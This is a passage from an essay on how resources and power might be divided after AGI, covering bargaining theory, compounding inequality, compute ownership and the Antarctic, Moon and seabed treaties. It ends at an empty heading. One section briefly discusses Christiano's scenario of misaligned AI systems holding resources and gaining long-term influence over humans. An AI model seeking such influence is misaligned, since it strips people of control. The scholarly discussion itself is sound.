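Forst says that philosophers often picture a mother dividing a cake and argue about whether the slices should be equal, but forget to ask who gets to be the mother. A dictatorship that met everyone's basic needs might be better than a destitute democracy, but he does not think it would be more just. Martha Nussbaum, whom he quotes, compares people who judge results by the procedure to a cook who promises good pasta because she has an expensive pasta machine. She has a point, since hungry people could reasonably care more about being fed than about how decisions are made.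 But Forst's distinction matters after AGI, when one company might be able to feed the whole world without letting anyone else decide anything.

He derives the minimum from what he calls a right to justification. Anyone who claims a good or a privilege must defend it with reasons that the people affected could share, and may not assume that those people already see things the same way. The worst off have a qualified veto over arrangements that fail this test. The veto is qualified because their objections must pass the same test, so they could not block a fair division just to get more for themselves.

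This gives Forst a starting point that does not specify who should own the asteroids. In a reply published with Forst's essay, the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni raises much the same dilemma that contractarians face: moral limits on a procedure cannot come from the procedure itself, and limits with no moral basis give nobody a reason to respect the result. Forst accepts that his principle is a moral one. Anyone who argues against it is already offering reasons, and so seems to concede something to it, but a party with enough weapons can decline to argue.

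Forst's minimum also requires more than its name suggests. He includes information, education and real opportunities to exercise control, with the power to demand reasons spread "as evenly as possible". If wealth gave people almost no influence, the parties could meet this condition and leave nearly all of the division of resources open, but if it gave them a great deal, the parties would have to equalise most holdings before they started and would have little left to deliberate about. AGI might increase the influence that wealth gives, since owners would depend less on human supporters.

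### Who sets the minimum, and who enforces it

Someone has to decide what the minimum contains. If philosophers decide alone, they impose their own view of justice on everyone else, but if the parties decide, they do so before they have equal standing. Forst would have the parties test each item by the same demand for shared reasons, which gives them a way to argue about each item but does not make them equals while they argue.

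*On the Circularity of Democratic Justice* proposes a compromise in which the constitution protects the conditions for fair debate, so that only a supermajority could change them, and ordinary votes settle everything else. The conditions must be demanding enough to prevent a majority from choosing plain injustice, but not so demanding that they rule out reasonable views, perhaps including Rawls's difference principle. The paper's examples of minimum conditions are a minimum wage, the absence of seriously damaging contempt for any group, and elected government with universal suffrage.

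The United States had a minimum wage and near-universal adult suffrage throughout the period that Gilens and Page studied. If their findings are even partly right, a minimum wage and the vote are not enough to give people equal standing in deliberation. A minimum wage would also do nothing for people whose work AI had replaced.

A supermajority rule protects a bad minimum as well as a good one. If changing the minimum takes 67 of 100 delegates' votes, 34 delegates from rich countries could stop the others from raising it. The parties could avoid this by letting a simple majority raise the minimum and requiring a supermajority to lower it. The rich countries' delegates would then worry that a majority could redistribute everything in the name of raising the minimum, and the parties would again be arguing about how much distribution equal standing requires.

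Enforcement is harder. A veto blocks new decisions but leaves the interim division in force. Forst would let B reject that division too, because nobody has justified it to B. Somebody would then have to make A stop collecting the income.

In 1789 the crowds in Paris did something like this for the French assembly, and workers have since done it by going on strike. Both might fail against a company with automated factories and guards. Such a company might still agree to a generous floor, since paying for everyone's advisers and living costs would take a tiny part of its income. It would have much more reason to resist a rule that stopped it from collecting the rest of that income while the others were still deliberating.

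## Whether early advantages grow, persist or fade

How much harm the circularity does depends on whether early leads grow, persist or fade. Suppose a company holds 60% of the world's computing power when the talks begin, and the talks last ten years. If its share falls to 52% by the end, the other parties lose some income by waiting but end up in a stronger position. If it stays at 60%, they could have got much the same terms at the start. If it rises to 90%, they would have done better to settle in the first week.

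### Resources, power and institutions

In *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (2005), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson describe a general version of the loop between holdings and power. Laws give some people *de jure* power, such as a vote or a veto. Others have *de facto* power because they can pay for an army or organise a revolt, whatever the law allows. People with either kind of power shape the economic rules, which affect who will be rich next, and the political rules, which determine who will have legal power next. A group that is rich today can therefore help write rules that keep it rich.

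The loop can also work against the people in charge. When trade with the Americas grew after 1500, the Spanish crown controlled much of it, but in England a large part of the profit went to merchants outside the royal circle. They used their money to support Parliament against the king, and Parliament later protected their property. This happened because a new source of wealth enriched people who did not already hold power. It is hard to see where such wealth would come from after AGI if the leading companies and governments owned the machines that made the discoveries.

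The political scientist James Fearon studied a related problem in a 1996 paper, *Bargaining over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. In his model, two states bargain over territory, and having more territory makes a state more likely to win a war. A state that gives up a province to avoid war is weaker afterward, and nobody can hold the other state to a promise to demand nothing more. In 1938, for example, Britain and France agreed at Munich that Germany could take Czechoslovakia's border regions, which contained most of the country's fortifications. Less than six months later, Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands almost without a fight.

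Fearon found that the weaker state will keep conceding, rather than fight while it still can, if the other side demands little enough at a time, because it would lose less by each concession than by a war. But it may fight over something indivisible that would shift the balance of power sharply. A country could give up chips one shipment at a time, but it would have to give up the only working factory on the Moon all at once. Under a framework that postpones the division of resources, the parties would still make many bargains like these over chips, power stations and launch sites.

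### A small model

The following model is only an illustration. A and B bargain repeatedly over everything they can produce together, and A's current share of it is s. If they disagree, a fraction k of the total survives, and they fight over it. The earlier formula for fighting over goods gives A's share of what survives, with current holdings in place of arms and m again standing for how decisive fighting is:

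f(s) = s^m / (s^m + (1 − s)^m)

Agreement saves the other 1 − k, which they split equally, so A's share in the next round is:

next share = k·f(s) + (1 − k)/2

In the 22-unit example, 12 units survive in anarchy, so k is 0.545, and the contract gives A 68.2%. If they bargain again from there and m is 1, A gets 0.545 × 68.2% plus half of the remaining 45.5%, which comes to 59.9%. The table shows results for other values of k and m.

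| k | m | A's share now | Next round | Round after | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.545 | 1 | 68.2% | 59.9% | 55.4% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 68.2% | 66.4% | 64.7% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 68.2% | 68.2% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| 0.545 | 3 | 68.2% | 72.2% | 74.3% | 75.5% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 68.2% | 86.7% | 94.7% | 95% |

When the two sides are nearly equal, each round multiplies A's lead by about k × m, so the lead grows only if k × m is above 1. Since k cannot be more than 1, m must be above 1. In the last row, k × m is 2.7, so a lead of one percentage point would become 2.7 points. Even then, A's share stops at 95%, because agreement still saves a tenth of the total and B gets half of that.

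In the middle row, each side keeps everything it has when they disagree, so the shares never change. An interim arrangement that lets everyone keep their property while they argue comes close to this case.

AGI could raise or lower k. If war became so destructive that little would survive it, k would fall and leads would tend to fade, since A would need peace as much as B would. But if A's robots could run an economy without anyone else, a breakdown in the talks would destroy much less, and k would rise. k would also rise if workers lost their leverage.

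As for m, AI would make fighting more decisive if a small lead in software let one side disable the other's weapons. It would make fighting less decisive if defence became cheap or even weak parties could do enormous damage. The worst prospect for B is a war that A is almost certain to win and that destroys very little.

The model leaves out a good deal. A and B look only one round ahead, whereas Fearon's states foresee how a concession will weaken them. If B could foresee the outcome in the last row, it would have good reason to seek an early power-sharing deal. The model also ignores economic growth, which could widen a lead without any bargaining or fighting.

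### When capital no longer needs workers

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In the past, machines needed workers to operate them, so as the rich bought more machines, each extra machine earned less, while workers became more valuable and wages rose. Once robots can operate the machines, this process no longer limits inequality.

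If everyone then paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and suffered no shocks, inequality would settle at a high level. Trammell and Patel suggest a Gini coefficient for income of perhaps 0.95, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person gets all of it. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

If the rich go on saving more or earning more, inequality keeps growing. Suppose A and B start with 15 and 7 units, and A's holdings grow by 10% a year while B's grow by 8%. A's share rises from 68% to 84% after fifty years and to 93% after a hundred.

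There are reasons to expect richer people to earn higher returns on their wealth. Young AI companies may grow fastest while they are still private, when only their founders, early employees and large investors can own shares. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Poorer Americans have much of their wealth in cheap houses, which don't contribute to making robots or chips.

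Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. For about 75 years they have, on average, grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines and methods made their underused workers much more productive. Imports would no longer have this effect once nobody needed the workers. Minerals would not make up for the loss soon, since natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income.

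Talent may also become easier to buy. Today a rich company can fail to recognise the best engineer, or she may prefer to start her own firm. With AGI, the company could run as many copies of the best available system as its chips allowed, and a newcomer with a clever idea but few chips would struggle to stay ahead. But large companies have often lost to small ones despite having more money, data and staff, and AI might not remove whatever held them back.

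Many family fortunes have ended because an heir spent them. Trammell and Patel expect more people to prevent this with trusts that limit their descendants' spending, and AI could make such limits easier to enforce. An heir who did spend the fortune could probably never earn it back.

### One country against the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, considers how a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. After AGI, the larger economy might grow faster, because it could use its output to build more robots and AI systems, which would produce still more output. Davidson illustrates this with a formula in which Y is an economy's starting output and c is a constant:

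output after t years = Y / (1 − cYt)

Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40 units and c is 0.001, so they initially grow at 6% and 4% a year. After ten years they produce 150 and 67 units, and after fifteen years 600 and 100. The larger economy's share rises from 60% to 69% and then 86%. The formula can hold only for a while, because it makes the larger economy infinite during the seventeenth year.

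Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. If all the other countries trade with one another, they grow like one large economy, so the leader must start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar change could take the United States to about 70%.

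No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would hurt the leader too. Davidson imagines a break that temporarily reduces every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that started with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and could then outgrow the rest. Because it could survive such a break, it might not need to carry one out, since the others might accept trade terms that let it pull ahead more slowly.

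Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make a lot of money by telling, say, German factories how to build robots. The robots would then be in Germany, and if several AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might also keep most of the profit. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a group of allies is most likely to do this, by extending their existing controls on chip exports.

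The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest. It describes how the Trump administration aims to make America dominant in AI, partly by exporting technology. These exports could make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but on Davidson's account they would also help those countries catch up.

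In the forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a commenter expects much less copying once AI systems do the research, because spies could no longer recruit human engineers who know the secrets. Even a small nation might then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Relying on AI researchers would help keep research secret, but customers could still learn how a robot works by buying one and taking it apart.

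Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. He supposes that it gains a monopoly on the best AI and then acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If the company doubled these holdings every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally estimated that doubling would take about a year at first, but he now thinks faster growth is more plausible. The company would also have to stop its government from intervening. He calls the scenario unlikely but surprisingly plausible.

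### Claims that outlast the lead

A technological lead should eventually end, because technology has limits that other countries will also reach. But the leader could make its advantage permanent by being the first to claim resources in space. Suppose the United States rises to 90% of world output and then, over several decades, falls back to 30% as other countries catch up. If it had claimed 90% of the solar system's resources at its peak, it would still hold them. Its smaller share of output on Earth would hardly matter, because there is far more energy in space.

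In this example, the United States claims no more than its share of output at the time. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system. Other countries might see the danger and stop it, or the leading country might persuade them that it would respect their sovereignty. In a podcast description, Forethought lists advantages of going first, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from earlier attempts, and the use of material already in space instead of cargo from Earth.

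Chips wear out and rivals copy designs, but a claim to an asteroid could last as long as others respected it. The parties could therefore prevent much of the lasting damage by barring claims to unowned territory, as existing treaties on space and the seabed try to do, even if they didn't restrict ordinary business on Earth.

### If everyone can copy the leader

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, gives a reason to expect shares to persist. Christiano imagines that AI systems with goals unlike ours control 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. An argument by Jessica Taylor divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If the AI systems find a good way to gain influence, each group can copy it. By symmetry, the AI systems and each group should end up with 1% of the influence, so humans keep 99%.

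In the talks, this means A cannot get further ahead by finding a clever investment, because B can make the same investment in proportion to what it owns. B would lose little of its share by waiting, but it would not catch up either, and the interim distribution could become the final one by default.

Christiano says that the assumption is not really true but is a useful approximation, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. For example, a group with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, and the group with the other 99% cannot copy this strategy.

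Another exception arises when some parties save more than others. If the AI spends everything on gaining long-term influence and humans spend only a tenth of their resources on it, the AI's 1% could grow to about 9%. A poor country that has to spend most of its income on food and hospitals could fall behind a rich one in the same way. Christiano notes that a majority might tax savers to reverse this.

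He also points out that a majority can copy a minority's strategy more easily than a minority can copy a majority's. If A's allies control most of the world economy, they can prosper by trading mainly with one another, but a few small countries gain much less by doing the same.

A comment quoted in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* objects that the symmetry argument applies only when one side's gain is exactly another side's loss. Technological races can make everyone richer or destroy a great deal, so the argument does not apply to them. The commenter also mentions failing to "steal" the strategy of investing in AI companies, which fits what Trammell and Patel say about private firms. Small parties also face a problem of scale, because a country with a hundredth of the leader's money cannot build a hundredth of an advanced chip factory.

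### Who has the chips

Computing power offers an early but imperfect test. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

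A lead in chips disappears quickly if the owner stops buying. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a company that held 40% of the total and bought nothing more would have 12% after a year and less than 4% after two. The five companies increased their combined share because they could afford to keep buying. That increase is a sign of a growing lead, but it covers less than two years, and the five compete with one another.

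One of China's largest AI data centres is in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and projects an increase to 141,000 by early 2028. If the world's total AI computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would more than quadruple in that time, so this site's share would fall by more than half. China could still make up the difference at other sites.

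Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. The leading AI developers do not yet use most of the world's AI computing power, though Epoch AI thinks they may take a much larger share within a few years. If relations broke down, a cloud company could cut off a developer's access, and the government of the country where the data centre stood could take control of it from both companies. Because the United States can use its law and police to control data centres on its soil, it has more bargaining power than a list of chip owners would suggest.

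A financial crash might not spread ownership either. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a railroad-style bust unless regulators act first.

### The case that early fortunes disperse

Goldstein and Salib think people who fear a permanent oligarchy are repeating a mistake Karl Marx made about industrialisation. Marx saw capital accumulating in few hands and predicted a crisis, but wages rose and democracies built welfare states. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie had enormous early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today.

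Their first explanation is trade. Whoever owns a resource at the start can sell it to someone who has a better use for it, so the final distribution may differ from the initial one. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have worried that trade might end in the far future if each party wants as many resources as possible and doesn't mind waiting, because one side could then gain only what the other lost. Goldstein and Salib reply that people can still specialise. One civilisation might develop better rockets while another learned to turn matter into computers, and by trading they could reach more of the universe and do more with it.

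Owners also face competition from substitutes. Someone who owns most of a resource does not control every discovery about how to use it. If the owner holds out for a higher price, others have more reason to invent a replacement.

Democracies can break up concentrations of wealth when markets do not. The United States split up Standard Oil, and governments tax high incomes heavily. Goldstein and Salib argue that if one private company owned all the AI labour, redistribution would be politically easy, because the company's owners would be a tiny minority of voters and everyone else would gain by taxing or expropriating them. Redistribution might slow growth, but the majority would have no reason to reverse it.

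*Gradual Disempowerment* warned that a state funded by taxes on AI would have little reason to listen to its citizens, much like one funded by oil. Goldstein and Salib answer that the typical oil state owns the oil itself, sells it abroad and needs few citizens to produce it. A government that taxes privately owned AI needs the owners to keep producing and paying, and its leaders still have to win elections. Norway has a lot of oil, but its government remains responsive to voters.

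Goldstein and Salib therefore oppose common ownership of space and equal shares for everyone. Common owners may overuse a resource or have little reason to improve it. If billions of people each own a tiny part of an asteroid, a company that wants to mine it has to deal with all of them, and any one of them can hold out for more money. They prefer clear, medium-sized property rights and would accept even "seizers keepers" as a way to assign them.

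### Who is paid for the asteroid

Even if trade moves a resource to the party that can use it best, whoever claimed it first can keep much of its value. Suppose A claims an asteroid from which it could earn 2 units, while B could earn 10. If B buys it for 6, A has 6 units and B gains only 4. If B had claimed it first, B would have kept all 10. If several other parties could also earn nearly 10 from the asteroid, they would bid up the price and A would get almost all of its value.

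Goldstein and Salib come close to saying this. They cite the standard theorem that markets can reach any efficient outcome from a suitable initial distribution, which means that different starting points lead to different outcomes. They also expect AI to make bargains much cheaper, and note that this makes the question largely one of "who starts with what".

Breaking up a company has a similar limit. The 1911 break-up of Standard Oil reduced the company's power over the market without taking away its owners' wealth. Shareholders received shares in the successor companies, and Rockefeller became richer than before.

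Substitutes can destroy a fortune. Electric light ruined much of the market for Standard Oil's kerosene, though cars soon created a larger market for its petrol. After AGI, however, the owners of the best AI would be well placed to invent the substitutes, and it is hard to imagine a substitute for energy in general. Specialisation would make B richer in absolute terms, but B's share of the total could still shrink and its position in the talks could weaken.

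The most important part of the argument is the political remedy, which depends on the power that is in doubt. When the American government broke up Standard Oil in 1911, it did not need the company's help to run its courts or its army. A government whose soldiers, tax inspectors and legal advisers were all one company's AI systems would find it harder to break up that company. Voters would still have *de jure* power, but they would need enough *de facto* power to make the company obey.

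Moving capital between countries is also easier than moving workers. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If the investor puts all new investment in the second country, it will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade at a 5% return, or after a year or less at a 100% return. Countries could agree on a common tax, but a country that stayed out might attract so much capital that it outgrew the countries trying to punish it.

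Goldstein and Salib would probably answer that wealth has always bought some political influence, and democracies have taxed the rich anyway. They point out that no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, and that elections, courts and divided government exist partly to prevent it. Weak parties might also keep some power to disrupt, because new technology could put dangerous weapons within reach of ordinary citizens. AI systems with little wealth might want redistribution too. Trammell and Patel similarly suggest that people could keep political power through their ability to destroy, even if they were no longer needed for production.

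Goldstein and Salib could add that the alternatives also require power, since an authority able to stop every company from claiming an asteroid would be at least as dangerous as the companies. They also judge institutions by their likely effect on welfare, so they could accept an unfair start if the result was better for nearly everyone.

This answer is persuasive for a country with working elections and several competing AI companies, and it gives such a country good reason to set its tax and ownership rules while voters can still enforce them. It is weaker when a government owns the only AGI, and Goldstein and Salib agree that democratic politics might work very differently in that case. It also does little for people outside the leading countries. American voters may be able to tax the data centres in the United States, but voters in Malawi could do so only through some international authority,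 which the founding deliberation would first have to create.

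## Interim rules while the division stays open: the seabed, the Moon and Antarctica

Governments wrote rules for Antarctica in 1959, the Moon in 1979 and the deep seabed in 1982, each time before they had divided the resources there. In each case, some countries were far better placed than others to take those resources. The three treaties are probably the best evidence available on whether interim rules can keep holdings from determining the outcome of postponed talks.

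### Antarctica: claims that cannot grow

By the 1950s Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom all claimed parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlapped. The United States and Russia made no claims, but both maintain a "basis of claim", according to Arctic Portal's *International Agreements*. Those nine countries and three others signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959).

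Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, no country gives up its claim or has to recognise another's. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. A government that builds ten research stations has the same legal case as it had in 1959. If Marta's harbour authority had adopted a rule like this, it could not have reserved the permanent fishing licences for that summer's boat owners, though Marta would still have had the summer's takings.

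The treaty also bans military bases and weapons tests, and any country with a vote may send observers into any station at any time.

The Antarctic Treaty treats countries less equally on votes than on territorial claims. The twelve original members have permanent votes, while a country that joins later can vote only as long as it does substantial research in Antarctica, for example by running a station. Decisions require every voting member's approval, so a rich country can gain a veto by funding research there, although it cannot gain territory that way. About half of the treaty's members now have a veto.

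The Antarctic Treaty allows any voting member to call a review conference after thirty years. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests that this may have made the treaty possible, because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctic resources would turn out to be. A majority at the conference can propose an amendment, but all the voting members must ratify it. If they don't all ratify it within two years, any member may give notice and leave two years later. The standstill continues until then, so a failed renegotiation does not immediately start a scramble for land. No member has called the conference. In 1991, the first year they could have called it, the members instead signed a protocol that bans mining.

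### The Moon: a promise to agree later

The UN General Assembly adopted the *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), usually called the Moon Agreement, which covers the whole solar system except the Earth. Under Article 11, nobody can own the ground or the resources in it, and landing or building there creates no ownership. The members promise to set up a regime for sharing the resources when exploitation "is about to become feasible". They must also report any resources they find, which would make it harder for one party to bargain over an asteroid whose value only it knew.

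Article 11 of the Moon Agreement does not set each country's share of the benefits from the Moon's resources. It requires the sharing to be equitable, with special consideration for the needs of developing countries and for the efforts of countries that have contributed to exploration. The second consideration favours countries that can afford to explore, so holdings would still affect the division.

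The United States and the Soviet Union, the only countries that had landed anything on the Moon by 1979, never joined the Moon Agreement. McGill University's *The Moon Agreement* quotes a declassified 1971 American memo, written when the Soviet Union was seeking support for its draft. American officials had concluded that the treaty "was proposed largely as a time consumer" and decided to support it. The commentary suggests that the two powers wanted to keep the UN's space committee from doing anything that might restrict them. A party that benefits from the interim arrangement may have the same reason to encourage long and serious talks.

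The United Nations' record of the Moon Agreement lists 17 members. France, Guatemala, India and Romania signed but never ratified. Saudi Arabia gave notice of withdrawal in January 2023, shortly after signing the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of non-binding principles for space exploration. It left the agreement a year later.

The Moon Agreement can be read as requiring international rules before mining begins, while the Artemis Accords let mining come first. Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty* quotes a clause in which the Accords' signatories affirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. The signatories also intend to use their experience to help develop international rules. Under the Accords, the countries that mine first will therefore have most of the experience on which others base the rules.

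NASA (2026) announced in August that Türkiye, a member of the Moon Agreement, had signed the Artemis Accords. Australia also belongs to both and considers them compatible. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory of the Accords in October (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). A UN working group on space resources was still meeting during the Legal Subcommittee's 65th session (United Nations, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*).

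### The seabed: new terms for the strong

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made the seabed beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind" and created the International Seabed Authority to manage it. Its sharing rules were much more detailed than those for the Moon. A company that wanted to mine had to propose an area big enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority would choose one half and reserve it for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. The applicant would usually know more about the site than the Authority, but it had little reason to divide the site unfairly because it might be left with the worse half.

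Other terms were harder for mining companies to accept. The companies had to sell their technology to the Enterprise on request, limit their production and pay $1 million a year before they began mining. Member governments had to help finance the Enterprise's first mine. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference would review the system, and three quarters of the members could eventually impose changes on the rest.

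The United States, the United Kingdom and West Germany refused to sign the convention. Congress had passed a law in 1980 to license American companies to mine the seabed, and in 1984 the United States and seven other countries agreed not to license overlapping sites. These countries had the technology and an alternative to the convention.

A new agreement in 1994 gave the industrial countries most of what they wanted. It removed the compulsory technology sales, the production limits, the duty to finance the Enterprise and the power to impose changes after a review. It also let groups of countries, including the main consumers of the minerals, block decisions in the Authority's Council. One seat among those consumers was offered to the state with the largest economy on the date the convention came into force. That state was the United States, so the clause is the kind of "rigged definite description"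 that Rawls wanted to exclude. Developing countries kept the reserved sites and the common heritage principle, and most industrial countries joined. But the US Senate has never approved the convention, so the United States remains outside.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under the 1980 law, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days. The company expects a decision by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Conservation groups have sued the American agency in charge for withholding documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026) announced on 4 December that the agency had found its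 own exploration application fully compliant.

Two subsidiaries of The Metals Company hold exploration contracts from the Authority and are suing it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes the suit as the first contentious case before the Seabed Disputes Chamber. The company can therefore pursue its claims under the treaty and its alternative to the treaty at the same time.

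The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, and more than 40 governments support a moratorium on mining (Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026)). The Authority's Council delayed the mining rules again in July, as Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports. The annual meeting of its 172 members then ended without a mining code (wallstreetONLINE's *Staaten einigen sich nicht auf Regeln* (2026)). The delay may well be good for the ocean, but it holds back only companies that obey the Authority, so those that bypass it may gain a lead.

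### Why the strong joined in Antarctica

A resource is easier to give up when nobody can use it yet, but that isn't always enough. Nobody could profitably mine Antarctica in 1959, whereas companies had already lifted metal-rich nodules from the Pacific floor in trials during the 1970s. Nobody could mine the Moon in 1979 either, yet the strongest countries rejected that year's Moon Agreement.

Strong states had much less to gain from the Moon Agreement than from the Antarctic Treaty. Without the Antarctic Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union might have faced an expensive military rivalry across a continent that seven other countries partly claimed. The treaty gave both of them access to the whole continent and the right to inspect each other's stations. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty had already barred territorial claims in space and nuclear weapons in orbit, so the Moon Agreement mainly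 added a duty to share. Strong states could mine the seabed without the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, but investors wanted a title that other countries would recognise. This gave weaker countries something to offer, though not enough to keep the convention's original terms.

This is a problem for a minimal framework that settles peace first and distribution later. Suppose A and B could gain 10 units from a full agreement, starting from fallbacks of 10 and 2. If a first treaty secures peace and gives each of them 4 units, their fallbacks become 14 and 6, and only 2 units of surplus remain. At the start A would have lost 5 units, half the surplus, by refusing to agree. After the treaty it would lose only 1 by refusing to discuss distribution, so B has given up most of its bargaining power by agreeing to peace separately. B should ask for some terms on distribution in the first treaty.

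### A standstill on new claims

MacAskill has proposed a ban on claiming space resources, which would extend the principle of Article IV to the solar system. Writing for Forethought, he also suggests adding a clause to new space laws that would make travel beyond the solar system, or claims there, conditional on international agreement. He thinks such a clause could be added without much resistance.

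A standstill stops a party from turning a temporary lead into a permanent title, but it may not stop that party from getting rich in the meantime. Antarctic research makes no profit, so this problem never arose under Article IV. If A mined an asteroid for ten years under a similar rule, it would not own the asteroid, but it would have the robots, the proceeds from the metal and ten years of experience.

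A standstill also protects older inequalities. When Article IV preserved the seven existing claims, most African countries were still colonies and had no chance to make any.

The parties could ban mining as well as claims. MacAskill estimates that leaving space resources alone for the time being would lower the ceiling on industrial growth by a factor of about a billion. He sees this as an advantage because it would slow changes that people might not be able to control, though people who were still poor at that point might disagree.

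### Income held in trust

Instead of banning mining, the parties could let someone mine and put the income in a trust. The common heritage principle suggests something like this, with an authority acting as trustee. Suppose an asteroid yields 4 units after A's costs, on top of the 22 that A and B can produce together. The final division depends on what happens to those 4 units during the talks:

| Who gets the 4 units during the talks | Fallbacks (A, B) | Agreement (A, B) |
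|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 2 | 19, 7 |
| No one until they agree | 10, 2 | 17, 9 |
| Each gets half | 12, 4 | 17, 9 |
| B | 10, 6 | 15, 11 |

Locking the income away and sharing it equally lead to the same division here. In practice, sharing it would probably be better for B, because B could then afford to hold out longer.

A trust prevents the disputed resource from strengthening whoever gets to it first. But it doesn't cover income from data centres on Earth unless the parties include that too, and most of A's income might come from those data centres for many years. The parties would also need to pay A enough to keep mining, and A would know its costs better than the trustee would.

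The trustee could itself become a problem, because whoever controlled it would control a growing share of the economy. Parties that didn't need it could demand better terms, as the industrial countries did in 1994. The trustee might also be slow. The Seabed Authority has existed for 32 years without agreeing on a code for commercial mining.

### Votes that money cannot buy

Each member state has one vote in the Assembly of the Seabed Authority, regardless of the size of its navy or economy. A similar rule at a founding would give Malawi a place in the talks and a say over the agenda, much as Cohen's formal equality requires.

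The rule would have to stop parties from buying votes. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* points out that most democracies ban this and would presumably ban other trades of political influence for money. But legislators normally trade votes with each other, and governments can pay for votes indirectly. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rose by 59% while it had a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. A secret ballot would make votes harder to buy because the buyer could not check how a delegate voted, but neither could the delegate's own citizens.

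Equal votes also leave a strong party free to walk out. In 1982, 130 countries voted for the Law of the Sea Convention and only four, including the United States, voted against it. Twelve years later, the majority accepted very different terms. If a majority demands more than strong parties will accept, it may end up with less than a slightly smaller demand would have secured at the start.

### Enough to say no

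The philosopher Karl Widerquist defends an unconditional basic income as a "power to say no", since people who can live without a job do not have to accept a bad one. A guaranteed minimum could give parties to a founding the same power. Suppose A must pay B 3 units for as long as they disagree. A's fallback falls from 10 to 7 and B's rises from 2 to 5, so the agreement gives A 12 instead of 15 and B 10 instead of 7, the same result as under Gauthier's proviso. If someone else pays the 3 units, B gets only 8.5 from the agreement.

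The minimum helps B only if B keeps receiving it after refusing an offer. If A can stop paying, B's fallback is still 2, and B may by then depend on the money. A monthly transfer from an AI company would therefore be a weak guarantee. B would be safer with its own power stations, farmland and chips, and with AI models it could run without permission. People should also be unable to sell their guarantee, or some might sell it as cheaply as Russians sold their vouchers in the 1990s.

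After AGI a decent minimum might be cheap to provide, but it would then add little to B's share through the formula. Its main benefit would be to give B more time to negotiate. Jonas would not have had to consider 250 euros a week in October if someone had been paying his rent. But the minimum would not protect B from threats of force, and it would do little to offset A's ability to wait even longer. If B's citizens were comfortable enough, they might also lose interest in the talks and let the interim division become permanent.

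### Expiry dates

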